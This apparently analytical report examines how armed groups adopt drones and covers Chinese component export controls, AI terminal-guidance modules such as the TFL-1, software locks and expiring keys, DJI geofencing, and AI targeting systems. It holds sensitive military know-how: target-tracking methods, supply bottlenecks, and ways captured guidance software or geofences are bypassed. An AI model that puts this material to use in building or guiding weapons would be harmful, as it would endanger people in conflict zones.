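Global shares need similar caution. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90% of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. If Myanmar's 2,100 strikes are part of the remainder, armed groups in that region must have carried out more than 18,900. The two figures probably cover different periods or use different definitions.

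### Whether any of these drones were autonomous

As of late 2026, no armed group has been publicly confirmed to have used an autonomous weapon. Drone pilots for Islamic State, Mexican cartels and Myanmar's resistance chose their targets through a camera and released the bombs themselves. The Houthis' long-range drones mostly fly preset routes to fixed locations.

Terminal guidance is the more likely first step, because companies already sell it for cheap drones, but no case is confirmed either. The Reuters article opens with a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle in Mali, which could mean it had guidance software. But the article also says that remote pilots fly FPV drones, and a skilled pilot's final dive can look the same on video. The FLA would not tell Reuters which types of drone it uses.

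Specialists who discuss AI and armed groups mostly treat AI in weapons as a future danger. In December 2025, JISS, an Israeli security institute, listed swarms and AI-enabled targeting as a growing risk. Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that armed groups had so far gained "human skill, not AI knowledge" from war zones.

Some claims about armed groups' use of AI concern how people prepare attacks. Niccola Milnes, a drone specialist, told ADF that AI "changes everything" because a group can use it to learn technical skills. Vision of Humanity reports that AI mainly helps terrorist groups get better at what they already did. A chatbot that helps someone modify a drone does not make the drone autonomous, although it could help them build an autonomous one sooner.

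The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), autonomous systems can operate with little or no data link, so they may leave no operator logs or video feeds for investigators. Even a government's use of such systems can stay hidden for years. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, and that human-piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" among the results. The public learned of this only two years later, when a drone maker described it to New Scientist.

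Armed groups have a stronger motive than governments to publicise a successful autonomous attack, since they film their attacks for propaganda and recruitment. They would also find the technology harder to develop. Paterson and Khalil write that AI-enabled navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. A group that bought or captured a finished guidance module would avoid most of that work. Armed groups have therefore probably not used autonomous weapons often, but a few undetected uses of terminal guidance would not be surprising.

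### Theories of who adopts

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations go to the rich, while cheap ones that require major changes favour younger organisations, which have fewer settled habits. Horowitz applied this to suicide bombing, which costs little but which long-established groups such as the Basque separatist group ETA never adopted.

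Horowitz's theory correctly predicts that small drones would spread widely because they are cheap. Its prediction that younger groups adopt new weapons more readily has held up less well. Myanmar's new groups were quick to adopt drones, but in Colombia the ELN, a guerrilla army founded in 1964, has also claimed drone attacks. The Karen National Union, which has fought Myanmar's governments since the 1940s, is linked to two specialised drone units, Federal Wings and Cloud Wings, that appeared after the coup. Old organisations can apparently adopt drones without changing their habits by adding new units.

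In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli expected drones to spread slowly because they need industrial, organisational and infrastructural support that many countries lack, let alone armed groups. This still describes long-range drones fairly well, since Hezbollah and the Houthis built their programmes with Iran's help. But small drones spread much faster than they expected, because commercial manufacturers had already done the difficult engineering and sold the drones to anyone.

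The Gillis' point that drones are hard to use well has proved more accurate than their forecast. Myanmar's resistance acquired drones easily but later lost its lead. In July 2025, DW quoted ACLED's judgement that the military might gain "a clear advantage" that year.

Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, who study armed groups' use of drones, objected to treating such groups as small, poor states. Research on governments had concentrated on large military aircraft, while armed groups were adapting commercial drones for local fights. Chávez and Swed later argued that both armies in Ukraine were copying methods that armed groups had pioneered. The evidence best supports their approach on which weapons groups choose. Islamic State, the cartels, Myanmar's resistance and JNIM all began with commercial drones and did not need an air force's infrastructure.

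Rassler is among those who emphasise falling barriers. He argues that armed groups' use of drones stays much the same for years and then changes in bursts, as it did with Islamic State, and that the war in Ukraine will set off another burst by making drones cheaper, faster, easier to use and longer in range. Rassler also argues that a group without territory, reliable suppliers or a state's help will find it hard to sustain a large campaign, though it might save up drones for a single large attack.

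Events in the Sahel since 2024 support much of this. FPV and fibre-optic drones reached Mali soon after they became common in Ukraine, and JNIM's drone attacks multiplied. But even at about 13 attacks a month, JNIM is far below Islamic State's peak, and it has not shown a range close to the Houthis'. Falling barriers to acquiring drones have so far increased the number of groups that have them more than the size of the largest programmes.

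None of these theories settles whether armed groups or governments gain more. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, Allen (2026) judges that easier access has given non-state groups an advantage. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke question the common assumption that such groups almost always adapt to new technology faster than the security services. Events in Mali fit Allen's view, while those in Myanmar fit Broekaert and Clarke's doubts. Defences probably explain the difference. Myanmar's army learned to jam drones and had help cutting off the supply of drone parts, while Mali's foreign minister was still calling adaptation to drone attacks "a critical issue" in November 2026.

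### Speed and reach compared with the rifle

Drones reached armed groups much faster than the Kalashnikov did. The rifle entered Soviet service in 1949, and China's first factory was not making it until 1956, so few groups can have owned one in its first decade. Consumer quadcopters with good cameras went on general sale around 2013. Islamic State was using them to drop bombs within about four years, and hundreds of groups had used armed drones by 2025. Armed groups could get the rifle only after governments had made it and given it away, but almost anyone can buy a quadcopter from a shop.

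Rifles still have a wider reach than drones. ACLED recorded drone use by non-state armed groups in at least 17 countries in 2025, while Killicoat found black-market prices for Kalashnikovs in 115. The two counts are not equivalent, because rifles can be for sale in a country at peace and the prices cover 20 years, but the gap is too large for these differences alone to explain.

Drones have also spread less widely within each group than rifles have. A militia that gets enough rifles can give one to every fighter, but a small team of pilots and technicians usually operates the drones, much as a crew operates a mortar. At Niono, JNIM's drones struck first, and then its fighters attacked the convoy on foot.

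## Control of components

An owner can replace almost any part of a rifle, so firearms law has to pick one part that counts as the weapon. This is usually the receiver or frame, the central housing that holds the firing mechanism. Under the International Tracing Instrument, which UN member states adopted in 2005, states should mark a part whose destruction would make the weapon permanently unusable, such as the frame or receiver. Jenzen-Jones calls this part the "primary controlled component". The instrument encourages but does not require states to mark barrels and some other parts.

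The rule lets authorities ignore springs, stocks and magazines. It suits the AK, which has one marked receiver, but it suits modular rifles less well. The Belgian FAL and the American AR-15 have receivers that split in two. Armies can now buy upper halves separately, with different barrels, so one numbered rifle may become several weapons over time. Some newer designs also let the user change calibre. According to Jenzen-Jones, there is no agreement yet on which part of a modular rifle is the controlled one, and the United States has not consistently regulated the part that fits the tracing instrument's definition.

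Controls on parts helped authorities keep track of guns, but they could do little to limit how many AK-type rifles existed. The states that produced most of these rifles made their own receivers. Export controls on machine tools would have had to bind governments that wanted the rifle to spread, such as the Soviet Union, which equipped a plant in Egypt. The gunsmiths of Darra Adam Khel did not need foreign parts or modern machines.

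A drone has no equivalent of a gun's receiver, the one part that defines the weapon. Ginn points out that a buyer can lawfully get the motors, battery, processor and radio from different suppliers before anyone has made a weapon. The flight controller, the circuit board that keeps the drone stable, looks like the nearest equivalent, but an owner can swap it and keep everything else. Most of these parts are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses. Controls on drone parts therefore have to restrict the parts that are hard to get elsewhere, which for small drones usually means parts that are hard to get outside China.

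### Where the parts come from

Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025) write in *The Drone Supply Chain War* that nearly every unmanned system on both sides in Ukraine contains materials and components from Chinese factories and refineries. Ukraine has tried harder than any other country to replace them, so its experience is a good guide to which parts are difficult to replace. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, writing for a Ukrainian industry group and a Kyiv think tank, estimated how much of each part Ukrainian firms were supplying in late 2025.

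| Part | Ukrainian share | What the Ukrainian makers still import |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | Carbon fibre, mainly from China |
| Control radios | 70% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | Circuit boards, processors, transistors |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Sensors and lenses |
| Motors | 12% | Magnets and bearings |

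The shares are approximate because they rely on what manufacturers said about their own output and the size of the market. But the order is plausible, since Ukraine has replaced most of the components that a workshop can cut, mould or solder, and far fewer of those that need a specialised factory.

**Motors.** A hobbyist can build a small electric motor by hand. The difficulty is making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost, the head of an American drone company told Tollast (2025) for the RUSI study *Drones*. Ukraine had no motor producers in 2023. One company, Motor-G, began mass production in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. Most small drones need four motors, so Ukraine's goal of 400,000 drones a month would take 1.6 million motors, about 16 times Motor-G's monthly output.

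Motor-G also depends on China for its magnets. Drone motors use neodymium magnets because cheaper ferrite magnets are too weak for their weight. China refines 98% of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, and makes over 80% of the magnets. One expert told Tollast that magnets from other countries would cost ten times as much.

A military order for magnets would be easy to hide among civilian purchases. A single wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of them. Tollast and the drone specialist Michael Dewhirst estimated that the purchases announced by Ukraine and NATO members could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is almost 30% of Europe's annual production but about 0.2% of China's, which the Snake Island Institute puts at 300,000 tonnes in 2024.

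**Batteries.** Chinese firms dominate the market for small quadcopter batteries, but South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese companies also make suitable cells, and Ukrainian workshops assemble cells into packs for about the price of imported ones. Electric cars and household electronics use similar technology, so a small order attracts no attention.

A large and well-known customer is easier to cut off. In late 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and stopped its battery supplies. Skydio had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military.

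The main processor on a flight controller is often a European design and the motion sensors are often Japanese, but the cheap supporting parts come mostly from China. Tollast found controllers that met American rules against Chinese parts for a little over $90, plus $90 for the matching board that drives the motors. A Chinese set of both cost $70. In an American survey of 200 companies, 44% could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

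Ukrainian firms make most of the simpler radios the country needs, using foreign chips. Digital video components are harder to replace. A video transmission chip may cost Taiwanese companies up to ten times as much as a Chinese equivalent.

Fibre-optic drones need many kilometres of optical fibre, an ordinary telecommunications product that Ukraine does not make. The Snake Island Institute expects a domestic plant to take years and tens of millions of dollars. Ukrainian buyers have complained that Russian customers outbid them for Chinese fibre after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offer.

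**Cameras.** Daylight cameras use the same kind of sensor as consumer electronics, and Japan's Sony is an established alternative to Chinese suppliers. Thermal cameras, which let pilots attack at night, are harder to source outside China because their lenses use germanium, and China controls over 80% of world production. Four Ukrainian companies now make thermal cameras, priced at most about 20% above foreign models. By some estimates, though, around 90% of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are still Chinese.

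**Onboard processors.** Terminal guidance needs a small computer between the camera and the flight controller. Tollast says boards with powerful chips from the American company Nvidia have made terminal guidance more accessible, but simpler boards can also support machine vision. Some of these simpler boards contain chips from Taiwan, and China has its own low-cost versions.

The computer board matters most for the forecast in the 2015 letter, since an autonomous weapon cannot work without one. It is also among the least distinctive parts, which makes it hard to control. Schools and hobbyists buy the same simple boards in large numbers, and nothing about a board indicates whether it will steer a toy or a weapon. Limits on the most advanced chips, which belong with the export rules on AI technology, would leave these boards on sale.

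### China's export controls

China restricted exports of complete drones first, then of their parts. According to the Snake Island Institute, China banned exports of heavier long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine in June 2023. That September it began to require export licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and in December it extended the controls to lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The broadest change for small drones came in September 2024, when China added motors, frames, flight controllers, radio modules and ordinary cameras.

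The next restrictions concerned raw materials. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and some neodymium magnets. Waiting times grew, and car makers in other countries slowed production. *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, reports that in October China announced further sweeping restrictions on exports involving its rare earths or related technologies.

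Enforcement has depended on the seller and the buyer. Small exporters have particular trouble getting licences, according to DroneXL (2025). UNITED24 Media reported that some Chinese manufacturers cut or stopped sales to the United States and Europe in late 2024, before stricter rules on declaring the intended use of parts took effect. China has also obstructed Ukrainian purchases through the Baltic states and Poland, according to UNN's *China restricts drone component supplies to Ukraine*.

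Component prices rose, although nobody has isolated how much of the increase the controls caused. Ukrainian manufacturers said in early 2024 that some parts had tripled in price. In June 2025 suppliers at a trade fair in Shenzhen were charging foreign customers more than double, according to Mezha's *Prices of Chinese drone components have doubled due to China's export controls*. By then the United States and China were also in a trade war, and high-end infrared modules in the American market had gone from $400–500 to more than $1,500.

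The quantity of parts reaching Ukraine did not fall while China was tightening its controls. The recorded value of Ukraine's drone component imports rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135 million in 2024. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* still judges that the restrictions kept Ukrainian production well below its potential. Demand was growing so quickly that imports can have risen and still limited production.

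The Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian industry council also questioned 30 manufacturers, and 12 reported delayed deliveries from China. The controls may not have caused all of the delays. One manufacturer said there was almost no delay from China itself, but that others in the industry had to queue behind large Russian orders.

Ukraine's dependence on Chinese components has probably fallen less than the trade figures suggest. China's share of Ukraine's component imports by value fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from suppliers in the European Union. Yet 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported parts from China. CSIS notes that Ukrainian firms had turned to European intermediaries to get round the restrictions, so some imports recorded as European may be Chinese goods.

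Russia has fared better than Ukraine. BBC News' *Ukraine fears drone shortages due to China restrictions* (2023) reported signs that, in October 2023, fewer Chinese drones and parts were reaching either side. But Tollast cites direct drone shipments from China to Russia worth $14.5 million in the first half of 2024, 72 times the value of those to Ukraine. Over 2023 and 2024, Chinese firms reportedly sent at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers.

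Russian companies have also been buying entire production lines for parts in China and moving them to Russia, according to DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The founder of one Ukrainian company said he had hoped to buy a Chinese factory's whole output, about 100,000 motors a month, but Russian buyers bought the factory first. Another Ukrainian manufacturer was suddenly offered motors with almost no wait by a Chinese supplier, whose big Russian customer had moved the production lines to Russia and no longer needed to order.

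### Parts in captured drones

The United States, the EU and their partners have tried the same approach against Russia, using sanctions and export controls on electronics. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports findings by Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators took apart 20 Shahed-136-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024. They identified the brand of more than 1,400 components. All but 15 of these came from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran.

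Old stock cannot explain all of this. One Shahed that investigators examined in April 2023 contained a Chinese component made in January of that year. The part had been sold, built into a drone and flown to Ukraine in little more than three months.

American brands account for 48% of the components that the investigators documented in Iranian drones. A part's brand is weak evidence of who sold it, because chip companies often design in one country and manufacture in another, and some of the components were counterfeit. The investigators found no evidence that the manufacturers had supplied Iran directly, or Russia after the 2022 invasion. Diversion usually happened later, among distributors and resellers. Many of the parts had needed no export licence when the manufacturer sold them.

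The countries the parts come from may be changing. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian intelligence analysts who examined more recent wreckage found that Chinese parts were the most common, followed by American and Swiss ones. The analysts also noted a marked increase in Chinese circuit boards, navigation modules and communication devices, which would fit a supply chain adjusting to Western sanctions.

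Western governments may have little control over the processors in Russian drones, even those from Western companies. Tollast cites a Ukrainian defence ministry finding that the Molniya, a Russian attack drone, has a flight controller with a processor from STMicroelectronics, a European company. The company has expanded chip production in China, so such a processor may never have been in Europe. Some Russian FPV drones use the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese computer board, for autonomous flight. Western sanctions can do little to stop Russia from buying these boards from China.

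Sanctions stopped some trade. A Russian maker of satellite-navigation equipment lost its European supply immediately after the invasion, but then bought more from a company in China. According to Hayes, procurement generally shifted to countries that do not apply the restrictions.

In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia assembled in the spring of 2024, only 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, against 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. Russia had apparently replaced much of its foreign supply for this missile and was using up older foreign parts. This is only one missile, but the investigators saw no such change in the Shaheds. Domestic parts are easier to find for a weapon built in small numbers than for one built by the thousand every month.

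Western governments now have a good idea of which goods to watch. The G7 and the EU keep a list of 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms industry particularly needs, and it covers more than 90% of the components in the investigators' sample. Governments find it harder to track who buys these goods, because a typical part is mass-produced, has no serial number, passes through several distributors and is often resold online.

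Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains back to a handful of large distributors. Putting pressure on those companies would be more practical than asking every chip maker to track every chip. It would need consistent enforcement, but Ukraine's sanctions envoy complained in Bloomberg's *Ukraine Raises Alarm Over Foreign Parts in Russian Drones* (2025) that the EU leaves enforcement to its member states.

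### Armies and armed groups

Controls on components affect armies and armed groups in almost opposite ways. An army's orders are too large to hide from its suppliers, and small price increases add up. If each of the 4.5 million drones forecast for Ukraine in 2025 cost $100 more, the bill would rise by $450 million. But a government can subsidise new factories at home, as Ukraine has done, or its companies can buy foreign ones, as Russia's have. Controls can delay a determined state and make its drones more expensive, but they are unlikely to disarm it.

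An armed group orders components in very small quantities. If JNIM lost a four-motor drone in each of its roughly 13 attacks a month, it would need about 50 new motors a month. No customs service could pick out an order that small from the trade in toys, farm machinery and camera drones. At the same rate of loss, an extra $100 per drone would cost the group less than $16,000 a year.

Unlike armies, armed groups cannot build a motor factory or negotiate with another supplier state. Myanmar's resistance groups reportedly came to pay $6,000 to build a drone, and at that price 13 drones a month would cost $78,000. That would strain a village militia, but a decade ago one Islamic State front company was spending about as much each month on drone-related purchases. Component controls are therefore most likely to work against poor groups that depend on a single border, and least likely to work against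 rich groups with buyers in several countries.

### A stronger lever than any for rifles

China has more control over the components of a small drone than anyone ever had over the materials for a rifle. Steel was available everywhere, and by the 1960s several governments had factories making AK-type rifles. Neodymium magnets have no second source comparable to China. When the Ukrainian company Vyriy set out in 2024 to build an FPV drone entirely from local parts, it still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. American factories were expected to meet only about 10% of US demand for these magnets in 2025, and a large rare-earth deposit in Norway will not reach full production before 2030. On this view, the world has, almost by accident, a better way to limit cheap drones than it ever had to limit Kalashnikovs.

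The obvious objection to controlling components is that China decides who gets them. Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute said of the Chinese, "They could just choose to supply or not to supply the Ukrainians." So far China has used this power mainly in its own disputes, against Skydio and in the trade war with the United States, while parts continued to reach Russia. It has not offered to use it for arms control in general, and has good reason not to, because a cut in magnet exports deep enough to stop drone makers would also stop car makers and wind-turbine manufacturers, which are much bigger customers.

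China's export restrictions also become less effective with repeated use, because each new one makes alternatives to Chinese parts more attractive to investors. In the Snake Island Institute's survey, 77% of Ukrainian manufacturers said they would abandon Chinese parts if competitive alternatives existed. Ukraine's own tax rules have helped slow the shift, since finished foreign components enter the country free of VAT but the materials for making them there do not. For now, low prices protect China's position better than its export controls do. Savchii and colleagues found that nearly all the component makers they interviewed could increase output but lacked orders because drone makers preferred cheaper imports.

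Selling motor production lines to Russia permanently gives up some of China's control over components, much as the Soviet Union gave up some control over rifles when it gave its allies the factories to make them. The motors from those lines will probably still contain Chinese magnets, but a country has far less control over where finished drones go when it exports only the magnets than when it exports the drones.

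## Control of software and AI targeting

The closest counterpart to software in the history of the rifle is manufacturing know-how. Once Bulgarian and Chinese engineers knew how to make Kalashnikovs, the Soviet Union could not take that knowledge back, and a government that hands over a guidance program cannot take it back either. But a set of rifle drawings was of little use to a guerrilla group without steel, machines and skilled workers, and every rifle cost money to produce. A guidance program needs only a suitable computer, and extra copies cost almost nothing.

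Software also goes out of date faster than know-how, which favours control. A rifle built to drawings from the 1950s still fires, but a program that recognises vehicles becomes less accurate as the enemy changes how its vehicles look. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models to deal with new decoys and camouflage. Anyone who copies a program gets only the current version, without the footage and staff needed to keep it up to date.

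### How software follows a target

Software can follow an object without identifying it. The pilot marks part of the video image, and in each new frame the program searches for the area that best matches it, allowing for changes in size and angle. It then measures how far that area is from the point the drone is heading for, and the flight software corrects the course. This repeats many times a second until impact.

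Recognising an object is a separate task that usually requires a neural network, a program that learns its rules from examples. People label thousands of images by outlining each tank or truck and naming it. Training then adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. In flight, the network outlines objects in the video and gives each one a label and a confidence score. A drone that searches for its own targets must be able to recognise them. A drone with terminal guidance does not need recognition because a person has marked the target, although recognition makes the lock more reliable.

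Commercial modules combine target tracking and flight control. In a demonstration that CSIS describes, the pilot flipped a switch when a truck came into view, and a red square appeared around it. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

Much of the software for autonomous drones is free. Ukrainian developers use open-source autopilots, which keep a drone stable and fly it between points on a map, and open-source computer vision frameworks. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, trained its recognition model on openly available data. The American manufacturer Skydio developed its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, told NPR that his earlier company had sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets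 and throw them treats. No government could restrict the basic methods without also restricting sports cameras, farm machinery and university courses. People worldwide also already have copies of the software.

However, free software is not enough to make a weapon reliable. CSIS reports that fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustment. Cheap onboard computers can run only small models, so developers train each model for a narrow task. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's summary of reporting by Le Monde, quotes a Ukrainian engineer who said that many developers were working on AI guidance but that reliable performance was "extremely difficult" to achieve. Soldiers on foot were especially hard to recognise without advanced optics.

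An armed group with a good programmer could probably use free software to make a drone follow a slow vehicle in daylight. To match a commercial product, the group would also need combat footage and enough drones to lose some in tests.

### The TFL-1 module

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 is a camera and a small computer board with guidance software. CSIS and Velhan both put its price at $50 to $100. A person chooses the target, and in the version Velhan describes, the module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. By July 2026 the company was advertising a range of 1,000 metres, according to DroneXL.

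Azhnyuk said in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times more effective and added 10% to the cost of a drone (Hubina 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). This is the seller's claim, but other reported hit rates provide a rough check on it.

| Drones | Who gave the figure | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small FPV drones, most missions | Ukrainian operators, to CSIS | 10–15% |
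| Ordinary FPV drones, highly skilled pilots | Ukrainian operators, to CSIS | 30–50% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS | 70–80% |
| TFL-1, first 10 test launches | A front-line unit, in Velhan | 100% |
| TFL-1, first 20 combat strikes | A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, in Velhan | About 50% |

The Nemesis figure is the most useful because it comes from a customer's use in combat. A 50% success rate is three to five times the usual rate for ordinary drones, but at most about two-thirds higher than a highly skilled pilot's, and possibly no higher. Because the figure is based on only 20 strikes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Azhnyuk's claim is therefore plausible for average pilots but probably too high for the best ones.

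The claim that the module adds 10% to the cost is less certain. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy offered a complete drone with a TFL-1 for 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448. A module costing $50 to $100 would be 11% to 22% of that price. But the exact share hardly affects the case for buying the module. If it doubles the number of hits and raises the drone's price by as much as a quarter, each hit still costs over a third less.

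With these savings, the module spread quickly. The Fourth Law first showed its products publicly in July 2025, when it announced funding from investors in the EU, the United States and Canada (Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). Velhan said around 20 brigades were using the TFL-1. The company also said that units would earn extra points for each confirmed strike with the module and could spend them on more equipment in a government-backed online marketplace.

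Other drone makers then built the module into their own models. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that Ukrainian Armor did so in April 2026. TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV producers, followed in July. By then, according to reporting cited by DroneXL, Ukrainian factories were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine's 2025 production forecast works out to 375,000 drones a month, so the company's share was probably between a twentieth and a quarter. Azhnyuk had predicted that most front-line drones would have this kind of guidance by mid-2026. The Fourth Law alone had not supplied that many, though its competitors also sell modules.

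On 1 December 2026, Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* reported that The Fourth Law was merging with Odd Systems, a maker of thermal cameras that Azhnyuk also runs. More than 200 drone manufacturers use the two companies' technologies, though some will be buying only cameras and not the TFL-1. Even so, the technology spreads far more easily than a licensed rifle, whose designers had to teach each new manufacturer to make it. A drone maker can install a guidance module without learning how the software works.

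Each module also contains a copy of the program. If half of the drones miss, thousands of modules a month may fall on or near Russian positions. Many will be wrecked, but some will still work.

### Software locks

Manufacturers have tried to make captured modules useless. Velhan reports that the TFL-1 is locked to Ukrainian systems and will not work on Russian drones, but does not explain how the lock works or cite any outside test of it. According to CSIS, operators of the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, must enter a PIN before each mission to turn on the targeting function. The Kalashnikov has no such lock, so a stolen one works for anybody who has ammunition.

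CSIS found that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption significantly delays the copying of AI software. A delay matters more for software than it would have for a rifle, because if Russian engineers take six months to extract a recognition model, the model is six months out of date when they get it.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), citing The New York Times, operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks, but it hit the wall of an apartment building instead. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other Molniyas, which are not sold in Russia but are available through resellers, according to Ruberry's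 *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The software was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the stored terrain images and the code that determined which objects to attack.

The code is also the best evidence that this was an autonomous weapon. The drones had no radio antennas, but a drone on a preset route does not need one. Such a drone would, however, have no use for a program that recognises propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and shows what the software was for, but not what it did in the last seconds of the flight. It is still much stronger evidence than a video of a drone diving. According to DroneXL, a CSIS analyst who follows the Russian programme considers these the first documented deaths caused by a Russian self-targeting drone.

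Russia had begun test flights of AI-guided Molniyas only in May, and its engineers may have decided that encryption was not worth the delay. By sending drones with unencrypted software over enemy territory, Russia let Ukraine read a program that no exporter would have sold it. An armed group that recovered an intact drone of this kind might obtain a working autonomous weapon, or at least an example to learn from.

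Locks protect best against casual theft. In 1997, Albanians looted their army's depots. Looters who did the same to a depot of PIN-locked drones would get airframes and explosives but no working guidance. Locks offer less protection against a state laboratory, and none against an owner who gives away or sells the codes. A group can also replace a locked module with an unlocked one, since drones are built from interchangeable parts.

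### Expiring keys

A key that expires would deal with some of these problems. The module would work until a set date, after which the unit would need a new code from the army or the manufacturer. A government could supply an ally for one campaign and later stop renewing the codes, whereas the Soviet Union had no way to disable the rifles it supplied. Neither CSIS's account of the VGI-9 nor Velhan's of the TFL-1 mentions an expiry date.

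Armies have good reasons to dislike drones that need a key to operate. A unit that lost contact with its headquarters could find its drones useless, and one software error could disable a whole stock. If the supplier is foreign, it could also use the key to stop the customer from using the drones in a war. Few governments would accept that, given that Russia's former licensees refused to let Russia veto their rifle sales.

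Expiring keys would cause the army fewer problems with small drones, though, than with most weapons. If a unit uses up its drones within two months, a key valid for three would seldom cause trouble, but the keys in stolen drones would expire before the drones had travelled far. Keys would help most with stocks left over at the end of a war, because they would expire unless somebody renewed them. They therefore suit drones better than missiles that an army stores for 20 years. However, manufacturers have to put the keys in the module before the drone leaves the factory, and at present soldiers and donors are asking for reliability and a low price.

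### What happened to DJI's no-fly zones

The largest trial of software limits on drones took place in the civilian market. DJI, the Chinese maker of the best-known consumer quadcopters, introduced geofencing in 2013. A geofenced drone compares its position with a list of restricted areas and will not take off in them or fly into them. A 2015 update added temporary restrictions, such as those around forest fires, and let some users authorise their own flights, according to Fortune (2015).

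DJI also appears to have used geofencing against an armed group. In late February 2017, while Iraqi troops were fighting Islamic State in Mosul, the company's app began showing large no-fly zones over Iraq and Syria. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that DJI added them quietly and that an outside analyst found them. DJI changed what its drones could do in a war zone after selling them, without anyone's agreement, which no rifle manufacturer could ever do with its rifles.

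Nobody has shown how much difference the zones made. Islamic State's drone campaign later collapsed, but the group was also losing the city and its workshops. The zones must also have affected everyone else who used DJI drones in the area, including the group's opponents.

In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security specialist Schneier (2015) predicted that geofencing would fail in the same ways as the copy protection on films and music. The drone maker DJI had to issue an update against unauthorised modifications. In its statement on the update, DJI said that the zones were there to inform customers about airspace where flying raises serious safety or security concerns. Schneier's objection is much less damaging to that aim, because a careless hobbyist near an airport, unlike an armed group, has no wish to defeat the software.

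DJI eventually gave up most of the system voluntarily. It began replacing the blocks with warnings in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium in January 2024, and did the same in the United States and the rest of the EU a year later. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* gives the company's reasons: regulation had developed, pilots knew more, and remote identification, a signal that lets authorities identify and locate a drone, had made the blocks unnecessary. The article adds that American restrictions on DJI imports may also have made the company less willing to help protect American airspace, but says this is unclear. In October 2026 DJI warned of a pirated version of its app that overrides flight bans and switches off remote identification (Seyfferth 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

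DJI's decision mattered so much because the company accounts for an estimated 90% of hobby drone sales in the United States. Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases* quotes DJI's description of geofencing as a "voluntary built-in safety feature". A law could make such limits compulsory for finished consumer drones, which would probably stop some careless users and unskilled criminals. It would do little about drones assembled from parts, which run whatever software their builders choose.

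### AI targeting systems at headquarters

An AI targeting system is much harder to copy than onboard guidance because the program is only a small part of it. Ukraine's defence ministry runs Delta, a system that receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day and uses them to plot enemy positions on a digital map. Soldiers can open the map on a phone or tablet. The CSIS study describes the work needed to add AI to Delta.

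In 2022 a group of volunteers, later the ministry's Avengers team, collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. These models lost much of their value after the Russian army retreated from northern Ukraine and most new footage came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. They would soon have been of little use to anyone who had stolen them.

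The ministry did not have enough staff to label the new footage, so volunteers and private companies helped, following common rules on matters such as resolution and season. The team also set aside a collection of test images, including tanks under camouflage or anti-drone nets, to measure how often the models were wrong.

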